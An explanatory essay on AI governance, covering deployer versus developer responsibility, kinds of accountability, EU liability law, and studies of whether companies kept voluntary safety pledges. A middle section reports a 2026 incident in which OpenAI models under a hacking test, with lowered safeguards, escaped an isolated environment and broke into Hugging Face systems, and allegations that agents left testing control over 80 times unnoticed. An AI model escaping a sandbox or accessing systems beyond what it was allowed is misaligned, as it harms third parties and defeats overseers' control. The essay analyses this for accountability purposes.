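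### Can a deployer answer for somebody else's model?

Addressing deployers makes sense in these economies because deployers know how they will use a system and whom it could hurt. PDPC contrasts a hospital, where a wrong answer can be a wrong diagnosis, with a clothes shop, where it is a bad recommendation. A model's developer may not know which kind of customer it has. Deployers are also subject to local law. India's central bank can inspect an Indian lender, but it has little power over a laboratory in California. There are also few frontier developers nearby to address. The researcher Anton Leicht told Perrigo that frontier systems come from the United States, "a little bit" from China and "basically nowhere else".

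One objection is that deployers cannot test or correct a model they did not build. Singh and colleagues note that evaluating models is expensive and often restricted to large technology companies and state-backed institutes. The bank that uses software to detect money laundering cannot retrain the model or inspect its training data. If the supplier updates the model, even a careful estimate of probability by the bank may become wrong.

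This objection is only partly right, because the bank can test the software and act on the results without access to the model's weights. It can run the software on last year's transfers, where it already knows which ones were criminal, and repeat the test after every update. If the results are poor, it can change the threshold for flagging a transfer, have staff check more cases, or switch supplier. It can also stop using AI for the task, which PDPC recommends considering when the cost of using AI ethically exceeds the benefit.

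These remedies suit frequent errors that the deployer can see, but they do little about the severe risks in the Seoul commitments. A bank has neither a reason nor the experts to test whether its chatbot's underlying model could help with a biological weapon. Even if the bank blocked such questions, somebody who wanted the answer could use the same model through another company. Only the developer can address this risk at the source, so guidance for deployers cannot replace commitments by developers.

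A deployer's control over a model also depends on the deployer's size. A large bank can demand test results and notice of updates in its contract, but a village clinic has to accept the standard terms. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, argued in New Delhi that every organisation needs access to "the turn-on and turn-off button", because a foreign provider could withdraw its service at any time. Mensch has an interest in this argument because he sells an alternative to American models, but he does identify a limit to a deployer's control, since a hospital cannot make a provider keep a rented model running.

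Language adds to the difficulty. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) reports that safety tests cover few languages. It also reports that when safeguards work less well outside English, the fault may lie in the model, the filters around it, or both. A Cambodian company whose chatbot's safeguards fail in Khmer may notice the problem before the developer does but not know how to fix it.

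Shared testing would help such companies more than another checklist. India's AI Safety Institute could test a popular model once on behalf of thousands of deployers. Singh and colleagues suggest that the Geneva summit discuss an international institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, that would audit models independently and account for local conditions. Developers would still have to fix any problems the auditors found, and the New Delhi commitments do not include a promise to do so.

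At the summit, Sarvam AI introduced a model with 105 billion parameters that supports 22 Indian languages. Because Sarvam is an Indian company, Indian regulators could require it to test and correct the model, which they can hardly do with a company in California.

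## Whom do the statements make responsible for safety?

In Seoul in 2024, companies declared themselves "accountable for safely developing and deploying" their frontier models. China's expert committee wrote in 2019 that developers, users and others share responsibility. ASEAN's guide describes deployers as "accountable for decisions made by AI systems". Someone harmed by an AI system could read all three texts and still not know whom to ask for compensation. One reason is that "responsibility" and "accountability" have several meanings, and the drafters rarely explain which they mean.

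### Four kinds of responsibility

In 1968 the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart illustrated the ambiguity with a ship's captain, who was responsible for his passengers' safety, got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship. Hart's own classification is slightly different, but a ship also works for the four meanings that matter here:

- A duty to act in advance. The captain has to post a lookout and check the lifeboats before anything goes wrong.
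- A duty to explain. After a collision, the captain owes the investigators an account of what happened, and has to hand over the log.
- Liability to pay for harm. The passengers claim compensation from the shipping company, even if its directors did nothing wrong.
- Moral blame. People may fairly condemn a drunken captain. If the cause was a hidden fault in the engine, perhaps nobody deserves blame, but the company may still have to pay.

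The four can fall on different people, so a text that assigns one may leave the others unassigned. Translation adds to the ambiguity, because the Chinese word *zeren* (责任) can mean a duty, responsibility in general or legal liability.

### Two early counts

Before any company had signed a pledge, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 documents in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* and found that 60 mentioned responsibility or a related idea such as accountability, liability or integrity. The documents rarely defined these terms. They named very different parties as responsible, including developers, designers, institutions and whole industries, and they disagreed on whether an AI system could ever be accountable in the way a person is.

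Fjeld and colleagues (2020), at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 documents in *Principled Artificial Intelligence*. They found accountability in 97 per cent of them, and safety and security in 81 per cent. The first figure is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the researchers counted many things as accountability, including audits, impact assessments, appeals and even care for the environment. Fewer than a third of the documents dealt with legal liability.

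Both counts are now history, since the researchers did them before ChatGPT and the company pledges.

### Who has which responsibility

The table applies the four meanings to the main statements. "Nobody" means that the drafters did not assign that kind of responsibility, although a country's ordinary law may.

| Statement | Short clause | Act in advance | Explain | Pay for harm | Moral blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
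| Japan, 2017 | "pay attention to the controllability of AI systems" | Developer | Developer | Nobody | Nobody |
| EU experts, 2019 | "safely abort an operation when needed" | Developer and deployer | Developer and deployer | Victims get redress, but from no named party | Nobody |
| OECD, 2019 and 2024 | "the proper functioning of AI systems" | Everyone active in AI, by role | Everyone active in AI, by role | Nobody | Nobody |
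| China, 2019 | "shared responsibility" | Developers, users and others | No named party | Nobody yet | Developers, users and others |
| China, 2021 | People are the "ultimate responsible party" | Officials, developers, suppliers and users | Mainly suppliers | Suppliers prepare compensation plans | People, never the AI |
| White House, 2023 | "internal and external red-teaming of models or systems" | Signing companies | Signing companies | Nobody | Nobody |
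| Canada, 2023 | Share information "as needed to avoid gaps" | Developer and manager, separately | Mainly the developer | Nobody | Nobody |
| Seoul, 2024 | "accountable for safely developing and deploying" | Signing companies | Signing companies | Nobody | Nobody |
| ASEAN, 2024 | "accountable for decisions made by AI systems" | Mainly the deployer | Mainly the deployer | Left to national law | Nobody |
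| Chinese companies, 2024 | "the oversight of all stakeholders" | Signing companies, under a named leader | Signing companies | Nobody | Nobody |
| India, 2025 | Liability by function, risk and care | Developer and deployer | Developer and deployer | Whoever is liable under existing law | Nobody |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" | Signing companies and their boards | Staff and auditors, to the board | Nobody | Signing companies, if "morally binding" means anything |

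(Singapore's framework would fill its row in much the same way as ASEAN's.)

Every statement includes a duty to act in advance, and most include some duty to explain. The column on payment is nearly empty, mainly because only a legislature or a court can make anyone liable, and an expert committee cannot. The drafters could still have recommended a liability rule, as India's committee did in outline, but the companies had an obvious reason not to propose a rule that could make them pay.

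The European experts were the clearest on how the parties relate. They wanted developers to build the seven requirements into their systems, deployers to make sure the systems they use and offer meet them, and end users to be able to insist that both groups do so. Duties for ordinary users appear mainly in the Chinese texts and in Japan's separate principles of 2018. The statements give the state few duties, except in the OECD's recommendations for national policy, the Chinese norms of 2021 and India's guidelines.

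Moral blame is the hardest kind of responsibility to assign from the statements. The Chinese committee's 2021 phrase *zuizhong zeren zhuti* (最终责任主体) means that humans are ultimately responsible and should not be able to blame the AI, but the committee did not specify which humans.

### Electronic persons

The European Parliament considered early on who should pay for harm caused by robots. On 16 February 2017, it passed a resolution on civil-law rules for robots by 396 votes to 123, with 85 abstentions. The resolution was a non-binding request to the European Commission.

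Take a warehouse robot that learns its own routes and one day breaks a visitor's foot. The visitor may be unable to show that anyone was careless, because the maker tested the robot properly and no one at the warehouse told it to go down that aisle. The Parliament asked the Commission to choose between two ways of dealing with such cases:

- Under strict liability, the visitor has to prove only the injury, the robot's harmful functioning and the causal link between them. Carelessness doesn't matter.
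- Under a risk-management approach, the person who pays is the one who was able to minimise the risk and deal with its consequences. This might be the warehouse, if it could easily have fenced off the aisle.

Of the European Parliament's two options for robot liability, strict liability is simpler for the victim. The other, risk management, makes whoever could do most about the danger pay, but the victim may have to wait while the robot's maker and its operator argue about who that was. The Parliament also suggested that liability should be proportional to the instructions people had given the robot and to its autonomy, so that the longer a robot's training had lasted, the greater its trainer's responsibility would be.

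To make sure that victims were compensated, the Parliament proposed compulsory insurance, as for cars, and a fund to cover damage by uninsured robots, both fairly conventional ideas. The dispute was about its request that the Commission examine whether, in the long run, the most sophisticated robots could become "electronic persons" responsible for making good any damage they cause.

Legal personality for robots has a precedent in companies, which are legal persons that a victim can sue without finding the guilty employee. But a robot, unlike a company, would have only the assets somebody gave it. A maker could limit what it pays by putting a small sum in the robot's name and leaving victims to sue the robot. In 2018 more than 150 specialists in AI, robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea. They thought it overrated what even the most advanced robots could do, and that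 legal personality would be inappropriate whichever existing model the EU followed. The practical case for it is also weak, since compulsory insurance would compensate victims just as well without creating a new kind of legal person.

In its 2017 resolution, the European Parliament said that, at least at that stage, responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot. In a second resolution in October 2020, it saw no need to give AI systems legal personality and asked for strict liability for the operators of high-risk systems, again with compulsory insurance.

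### What became of the European liability rules

The Commission did not follow either resolution closely. In September 2022 it proposed two directives, EU laws that each member state has to write into its own law.

The AI Liability Directive would have helped people claiming that somebody was at fault. If a firm's recruitment software rejected an applicant because of her ethnic origin, she would still have had to show that the firm or the developer had broken a duty of care. But a court could have ordered them to disclose evidence about a high-risk system, and sometimes presumed that the breach caused the rejection unless the defendant proved otherwise. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and did so later that year. The applicant therefore depends on her own country's rules on fault and evidence, and on discrimination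 law.

The EU adopted the revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024, and it applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and the developer as its manufacturer. If a defective product injures someone, the manufacturer has to pay even if it took every care. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect where technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult. A manufacturer can also be liable for a fault it introduced in an update.

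The Parliament's first option of 2017, strict liability, has therefore become law for defective products, without the compulsory insurance. But the directive is narrower than the resolution. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they do not use solely for work, and the loss or corruption of data that they do not use for work at all. This list does not include rejection by biased recruitment software. A deployer is normally not liable under the directive unless it has substantially modified the product.

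### The Hugging Face incident

On 16 July 2026, the model-sharing site Hugging Face disclosed that an intruder had reached some of its internal datasets and several credentials. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the whole intrusion. The company found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site. It did not know whose system it was until OpenAI announced five days later that its own models were responsible.

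OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack when they escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) reports that the models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and that OpenAI had lowered their safeguards for the test.

Two lawsuits followed, neither brought by Hugging Face. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit group, sued OpenAI on 29 September. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on 16 November. As of early December, the claims described below from the two complaints are allegations, not court findings.

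### Who should have prevented it?

OpenAI trained the models and ran the test, so it was both developer and deployer, and no customer was involved. This makes the case simpler than most, but several of the statements still don't apply well to it.

In the White House commitments of 2023, OpenAI promised to test new models for hacking ability before release, and it was running such a test when the breach happened. It had made no promise about what a model might do to outsiders during the test. Japan's experts had recommended sandbox trials nine years before the breach, and OpenAI used a sandbox. But their guidelines exempt secure laboratories, so until the models got out, OpenAI could have argued that the guidelines did not yet apply.

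The European experts' questions are more useful here. They would have asked OpenAI whether it could detect harmful effects and had a procedure for stopping safely. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI ignored obvious signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had left the test environment. If that is true, a stop button would have made little difference, because nobody would have known to press it.

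OpenAI had also signed the Seoul commitments, under which a company stops developing a model if it cannot keep the model's risk below the threshold the company has set. Whether this applied in July depends on where OpenAI had set its threshold for hacking. China's 2021 norms would have required that people be able to suspend the models at any time, but would not have specified who at OpenAI was responsible for doing so. ASEAN's guide is of little help here because it is mainly for companies that use AI systems for ordinary commercial purposes.

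The 2026 Accord fits best. Its first layer of controls should prevent this kind of access, and the other three check that it does. The Accord came too late for Hugging Face, since OpenAI's president signed it on 29 September, the day LASST filed its suit.

Hugging Face also had duties. The OECD expects everyone active in AI to manage risks according to their role, and a company that stores other people's models has to guard them. Hugging Face did catch the intruder itself, largely with its own AI.

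### Who owed an explanation?

Although Hugging Face was the victim, it was the first to explain the incident, and did so within days. In July OpenAI promised a technical report but, as Fortune noted, gave no date. It has since published that report and a separate independent one, and says it has notified the affected organisations.

The state is not satisfied with what OpenAI has disclosed. According to Smalley, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then refused to give details of all the incidents. The complaint describes OpenAI's response to subpoenas as "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. A coalition of attorneys general has also demanded more transparency. *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*, from the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office,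 describes the model as "released". If it means the unreleased model, this is a mistake, and it matters because the 2023 promises to publish reports apply to significant new models that a company releases to the public. OpenAI therefore owed no report under them on a model it was still testing.

The Seoul text is stricter because, under it, companies should share with trusted actors even the details they withhold from the public. It is unclear whether the attorney general of one American state counts as a trusted actor.

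### Who pays?

None of the statements contains an answer, so the plaintiffs in a lawsuit against OpenAI rely on existing law, much as India's committee would have advised. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) reports that LASST accuses OpenAI of breaking California's laws on unfair competition and unauthorised access to computers, and asks for a court order against further break-ins. A private party can sue for unfair competition in California only if it has itself lost money or property, and LASST argues that it had to divert work and resources to the incident. OpenAI says the suit is without merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

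OpenAI cannot defend itself by saying that the models acted alone. A California law signed in 2025 denies this defence to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The law expresses the Chinese committee's 2021 idea in a form that a judge can apply. OpenAI may still use other defences, such as disputing that it caused the harm or could have foreseen it. AGORA notes that a defendant may also argue that others were at fault.

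As evidence of foreseeability, the state cites OpenAI's own warnings about AI-driven cyberattacks, which go back almost ten years. The argument is reasonable, but unfortunately a company that had kept quiet about the danger could more easily claim not to have foreseen it.

The state wants OpenAI to return money that people and organisations lost, and to pay a civil penalty of up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the penalty would be at most $200,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. A court could count differently, for example one violation for every customer OpenAI misled. The state also demands that OpenAI give up its profits from risky practices (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*), which could cost the company far more.

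Bonta also alleges that OpenAI's public promises about safety were deceptive. If a court agrees, even a voluntary promise may carry some legal risk.

### Who is to blame?

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Bonta blames a culture that puts growth before safety. The two views are compatible, since a company with such a culture need not intend harm. LASST goes further than Delangue, alleging that employees or officers acted with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness".

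*California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit seems to target one company for a problem that "every major AI lab" has found. This has some force as a point about blame, because it is unfair to condemn one company for what all of them do. But it is a poor answer to who should pay Hugging Face's costs, since no other company's models broke into Hugging Face that week.

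### If everyone is responsible, is anyone?

One argument for shared responsibility is that several parties can often prevent the same harm. OpenAI could have watched its test more closely, the makers of any flawed software could have found the flaws first, and Hugging Face could perhaps have limited what an intruder could reach. If only one of them had a duty, the other two would have less reason to take care. Developers and deployers also know different things about a model, which is why Canada's code gives them separate duties to monitor it.

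The main objection is what the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the "problem of many hands" in 1980. When many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the result. Learning machines add a second difficulty, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a "responsibility gap" in 2004. If nobody could have predicted what a machine would learn to do, it may seem unfair to blame anybody for it.

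LASST raises a current version of the objection in its complaint. OpenAI and other technology leaders had signed a letter calling on organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority. LASST calls this "externalizing the harms" of unsafe decisions, because everyone else would have to pay for protection against risks that the developers create. The letter may still be good advice, since criminals will use capable models whatever OpenAI does. But saying "we all have a part to play" can easily shift the cost of protection from the developer to others.

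The objection is much stronger for compensating victims than for preventing harm. Two parties watching for risks are usually better than one, provided each knows which risks to watch for. But a victim needs someone who will pay, and a principle like the Chinese committee's "shared responsibility" leaves her to find out who that is.

When several companies share responsibility for harm, joint and several liability lets the victim claim full compensation from any one of them. Suppose an AI agent causes €1 million of damage, and a court puts 70 per cent of the fault on the developer, 20 per cent on a software supplier and 10 per cent on the deployer. The victim can collect the whole €1 million from the developer, which then has to recover €300,000 from the other two. If the supplier has gone bankrupt, the developer bears its €200,000 share, and the victim is still fully compensated. The revised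 European directive applies a rule of this kind to defective products.

This can be harsh on a rich company that was only slightly at fault. It also works only if someone is liable, and a court may find that nobody was negligent. Strict liability would remove the need to prove negligence, so the European Parliament was right to consider the two questions together.

The Hugging Face case hardly tests how responsibility would be divided, because one company did nearly everything. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a shop rented one company's agent, which was built on a second company's model, and connected it to a third company's payment tool. If the agent emptied a customer's account, California's law would stop the shop and the developers from blaming the AI, but each could still blame the others.

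## Have companies done what they promised?

By the end of 2024, none of the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had published evidence of keeping all of them, though a company can keep a promise without telling anyone. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, only 12 of the 20 companies that had promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework had done so. The other eight had broken their promise. Most of the evidence comes from what companies choose to publish, so we can learn much less from it about their conduct than about their documents.

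### Thirty yes-or-no questions

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on the commitments' wording. It counts only evidence that the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024, not leaks or press reports, so a company could raise its score simply by publishing more.

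The average was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. Apple came last with 13 per cent, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The averages for each promise varied even more:

| Promise | Average score |
|---|---|
| Labelling of AI-generated sound and pictures | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
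| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Work on society's problems | 35% |
| Outside reporting of flaws | 34% |
| Protection of model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. (The 17 per cent comes from the abstract. The results section has 22.9 per cent, apparently because one table credits Palantir with all three indicators, while the text counts it among the eleven zeros. The discrepancy changes the overall average by less than one point.)

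The red-teaming result may be more worrying, since testing was the main safety promise. Only seven companies earned the point for testing by their own staff. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their tests covered every danger on the White House list, though some others came fairly close. Adobe got no point because it described internal red-teaming of its image generator, Firefly, but not which risks the testers looked for.

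### How a company gets a zero

One of the three indicators on model weights is a "robust insider threat detection program". It concerns employees who might copy the weights and sell them. Wang and colleagues scored it like this:

1. They turned the phrase into a criterion. The company must have a programme for detecting insider threats that covers its models or AI services.
2. They read the company's policies, technical reports and blog posts, and used the AI search service Perplexity to look for anything they had missed.
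3. Two of them scored the company independently, each with a quotation to justify the score. Across the whole study, the two agreed on 363 of 480 scores, and all the authors discussed the rest.
4. They gave Anthropic a one, because its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, indicates that it has an insider risk programme. Amazon got a zero because they found nothing specific to its Nova models. OpenAI also got a zero.

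Amazon's score of zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence of a programme to catch dishonest employees. Amazon runs one of the world's largest cloud businesses, so it would be surprising if it did nothing to catch them. It may have a good programme that it doesn't publicise, a general programme that doesn't cover its models, or no programme at all, and it would score zero in each case. A company with a good programme has kept its promise even if it says nothing publicly, because only the promise on public reporting required companies to publish evidence of what they had done.

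Companies have to keep the details from thieves, but this doesn't justify complete silence. Anthropic revealed that its programme exists, which is of little use to a thief, and other companies could do the same.

A score of one can also mislead. Anthropic's policy shows that a programme exists, but not that it is "robust", and nobody outside the company tested it for this study.

### Is 53 per cent too high or too low?

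Wang and colleagues gave eight of the 16 companies full marks for labelling generated sound and pictures because they had no flagship model that produced either. Leaving those scores out brings the overall average down to about 50 per cent. However, companies that hardly develop models could still score zero for not describing how they protect model weights.

They were also generous where the wording was vague. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. But they did not simply accept what companies said about themselves. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty but got no point because it had not specified that the scheme covered its AI.

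A company may also get a zero for something it never promised. The researchers scored each company's flagship model and took Microsoft's to be Phi-4. Phi-4 is a small model, and the July 2023 promise to test probably never covered it, because that promise applied only to models beyond the industry frontier.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74 per cent of the 30 available points, and the other ten companies averaged 41 per cent. Membership itself could earn two points, for sharing information, but the gap is about ten points. The better explanation is that the White House wrote the promises with large developers in mind. Comparing Palantir with OpenAI on these indicators therefore makes little sense, and I would put more weight on the differences among the six members.

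An earlier investigation reached a similar conclusion. Wang and colleagues report that in 2024 the journalist Melissa Heikkilä asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on technical measures such as red-teaming and watermarks, but less on sharing information and letting outsiders report flaws.

The scores are now almost two years old. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, has published the more recent *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), but it does not measure companies against the White House promises. It credits Anthropic with solid tests of whether its models can do AI research by themselves or scheme against their developers. It also praises the company for publishing its system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. This is more openness than Anthropic promised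 in 2023, but one company's progress does not show how the average for all 16 companies has changed.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signatories

The promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check, because a company that has not published one has broken it. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had not published a framework by December 2025: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR had listed the same six companies in March 2025.

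The number of frameworks is an imperfect guide to how companies behave. Zhipu is on METR's list, yet it released its GLM-5.3 model in stages in 2026, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. A framework might require this sort of precaution. DeepSeek never signed in Seoul but has published a risk policy. A company can also publish a framework and ignore it. The International AI Safety Report, an assessment by independent experts, warned in November 2025 that implementation "can be mixed", as summarised in the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).

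### What the frameworks commit companies to

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed all twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under four headings: finding risks, analysing risks, reducing risks, and deciding who is in charge.

Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. Stelling and colleagues also combined the best score any company achieved on each criterion into one imaginary framework, which scored 54 per cent. A company could therefore score three times the median by copying things its competitors had already put in writing. This weakens the excuse that the science is too young, at least for governance, where the imaginary framework scored 75 per cent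 and the median was 20 per cent. For example, the median score for appointing a senior executive to oversee risk was zero, although doing so requires no new science.

The standard is demanding, and the researchers accept that low scores may be natural in a field that has not had decades to learn from accidents, as aviation has. Nobody in Seoul promised to meet these 65 criteria, so a score of 18 per cent does not mean that a company kept only 18 per cent of its promises. The researchers work at SaferAI, which studies AI risk management, and one of them, Siméon Campos, was also the lead author of the proposal from which they took their criteria.

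The criteria on risk tolerance come closest to what the companies promised. In Seoul, they promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to be able to assess whether a model had crossed them. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds depend on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. Suppose a company promises to pause if a model poses a "severe" cyber risk, and the model then breaks into 30 of 100 test networks. Its managers could pause or continue and still claim to have followed the framework.

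Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Some companies have weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Unless a company records what it changed and why, outsiders can't easily tell whether it changed a commitment because it learned something or because the commitment was inconvenient.

By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated longer, more detailed frameworks. The Future of Life Institute still judged that they had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear decision-maker. These are largely the same weaknesses that Stelling and colleagues described. The institute credited Anthropic with committing to third-party audits, but also wanted the company to reverse changes it had made in version 3.0 of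 its policy.

These studies assess what the frameworks contain. Somebody has to see a company's test results and internal decisions to find out whether it follows its own framework. The lawsuits against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in may reveal some of these.

### What Chinese companies disclosed

In July 2025, seven months after the first companies signed the Chinese pledge, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying it out. CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a research report on AI safety governance, counts 22 signatories, so at least four had disclosed nothing that July, although five of the 22 had only recently joined. The disclosures cover 43 typical practices, such as how companies organise their safety teams, set baselines for risk, red-team their models and respond to emergencies.

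Concordia AI complained that the disclosures were generic, and generic practices are hard to check. "We red-team our models" could describe an afternoon's work by two people or a month's work by forty specialists. CAICT's report includes some more specific examples. The speech-technology company iFlytek, for instance, audits the code of its training platform and has testers try to break in, which is close to what it promised on infrastructure. But CAICT does not give the results of these tests.

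I found no sign that anyone independent has checked the disclosures. CAICT collected them, runs the website where they appear and helped to write the pledge. In January 2026 it still described testing whether disclosures are true as something the industry could do in future. CAICT's July 2025 announcement, which the security news site Secrss (2025) republished, said that foreign colleagues at the Shanghai conference had highly praised the companies' work, but this doesn't show that the disclosures are accurate.

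CAICT could do more, because it already runs a safety benchmark of more than a million test items for large models. The benchmark can test how a finished model responds to an attack, but companies promised to red-team their models before release. To verify that, CAICT would also need to see dated test records.

Observers disagree about whether the disclosures count as compliance. AI Frontiers wrote that none of the Chinese signatories of the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Defenders of the companies reply that DeepSeek and others had by then reported how they were carrying out the Chinese pledge.

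The two sides disagree partly because they are discussing different pledges. AI Frontiers was right about Seoul, since all three Chinese signatories appear on METR's list of companies without a framework. But DeepSeek never signed the Seoul pledge, and lacking a Seoul framework does not breach the Chinese pledge. The defenders are right to give some credit for the July disclosures, which partly fulfil the fifth Chinese commitment, to disclose how companies manage safety. For the other commitments, the only public evidence is the companies' own statements.

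The evidence from 2026 is mixed. China Economic Review reported that Chinese AI firms had published safety test results for only 3.6 per cent of their models. The companies had promised to carry out tests but had not promised to publish the results, so this is another case where missing information may or may not mean a broken promise. According to AI Safety in China, ByteDance set up a new safety department. Its subsidiary Volcano Engine had promised a specialised team in December 2024, but outsiders cannot tell whether the department strengthened an existing team or provided one that was missing.

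CAICT suggests why even sincere companies may struggle to keep their promises. In large firms, AI safety usually belongs to one business department, which has to coordinate engineers, lawyers and the people who run the computer systems. CAICT writes that a small department has difficulty getting a large group to act. Meanwhile, Concordia AI reports that 13 Chinese companies signed a new set of commitments on agents in early February 2026, weeks after CAICT had described verification of the earlier ones as future work.

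### Would they have done it anyway?

Companies may have promised what they were already doing, so the pledges might have changed nothing even if every company had kept every promise. OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023, four months before it promised the White House to use outside testers. Anthropic published its first safety framework in September 2023, eight months before the Seoul summit, where companies promised to publish such frameworks. A researcher who gives either company a point for these practices is not necessarily measuring an effect of the pledge.

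The scores from Wang and colleagues fit this suspicion, since companies did best where they had a commercial reason to act. All 16 companies reported what their models can do, which is also advertising, but only five published safety evaluations.

To measure a pledge's effect, a researcher would need to compare companies that signed with similar companies that did not, before and after the pledge. Suppose that 4 of 10 signatories red-teamed their models before signing and 7 did so a year later. If the number among 10 similar non-signatories rose from 3 to 6 over the same year, the pledge probably had no effect, and something else led more companies in both groups to red-team.

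It is hard to tell whether the White House commitments changed what companies did. Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, so there is no score from June 2023, before the first companies signed. Nearly all the leading American developers signed, which leaves few similar companies for comparison. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that signatories report what they changed because of a commitment, although companies would be tempted to exaggerate.

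The timing of the frameworks is the best evidence that a pledge made a difference. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI published theirs in February 2025, the month the Seoul promise fell due, although xAI's was only a draft. Four competitors are unlikely to have independently finished similar documents within weeks of each other, so the pledge probably affected at least when they published, and perhaps whether they did. It is harder to credit the pledge with the 2026 updates, which the Future of Life Institute notes came as deadlines approached under American and European laws.

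### An experiment with a code of ethics

When nobody signs a set of principles, there is no list of companies to score. However, *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, by Andrew McNamara, Justin Smith and Emerson Murphy-Hill, describes a 2018 experiment with a control group. The ACM, a large professional society for computing, had recently revised its code for the first time since 1992.

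Researchers gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short stories about ethical problems in software and asked how they would decide. They told some participants to consider the ACM's code of ethics, and observed no effect on their answers compared with those of a control group.

This result is discouraging for anyone who expects a committee's principles to work simply because developers read them. But people answering questions about a story have nothing at stake, and an experiment with 168 participants could have missed a small effect. It also did not test what happens when an employer trains its staff in a code and disciplines those who break it. The experiment took place four years before ChatGPT and concerned software in general. It did not reproduce the situation in today's AI industry, where managers usually decide whether to release a frontier model,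 often under pressure from competitors.

### A standard that companies can fail

Even so, supporters of pledges can argue that a pledge sets a public standard that others can use to show when a signatory has failed. METR could name six companies without a framework because those companies had promised to publish one by a certain date. Nobody could draw up a similar list for Japan's 2017 guidelines, because no company signed them and their instruction to "pay attention to" controllability has no deadline. A public failure can also lead journalists to ask questions and customers to go elsewhere, and California's attorney general is now arguing in court that OpenAI's promises about safety deceived the public.

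I find this reply convincing for the Seoul frameworks but much less so for most of the White House promises, because it works only if people can see when a company has failed. No one can show that a company has failed at "advancing privacy". Also, only companies that accept a public standard can be criticised for breaking it. Mistral has broken a promise by not publishing a framework, but a rival that never promised anything has broken none, even if its models are more dangerous. Companies will learn to promise less if critics punish only broken promises.

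Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and open to public verification. They suggest, for example, that each company report six months after signing what it has done for each commitment. These recommendations have partial precedents. In the White House's separate 2024 commitments on sexual images made without consent, Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties because they run different platforms. Anthropic has a web page listing what it says it has done for each of its voluntary commitments.

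The promise about insider threats shows how much the wording matters. A testable version might read:

> By 30 June, the company will record all access to the weights of its most capable model and investigate unusual copying within 24 hours. Twice a year, a named outside firm will stage a theft without warning and publish whether the company detected it in time.

The first sentence replaces "robust" with two things that a company either does or does not do, and the date makes clear when it has failed to do them. The staged thefts largely solve the problem of secrecy, because the public learns whether the alarm worked without learning how it works. A company without a programme could no longer use secrecy to look the same as a company with a good one.

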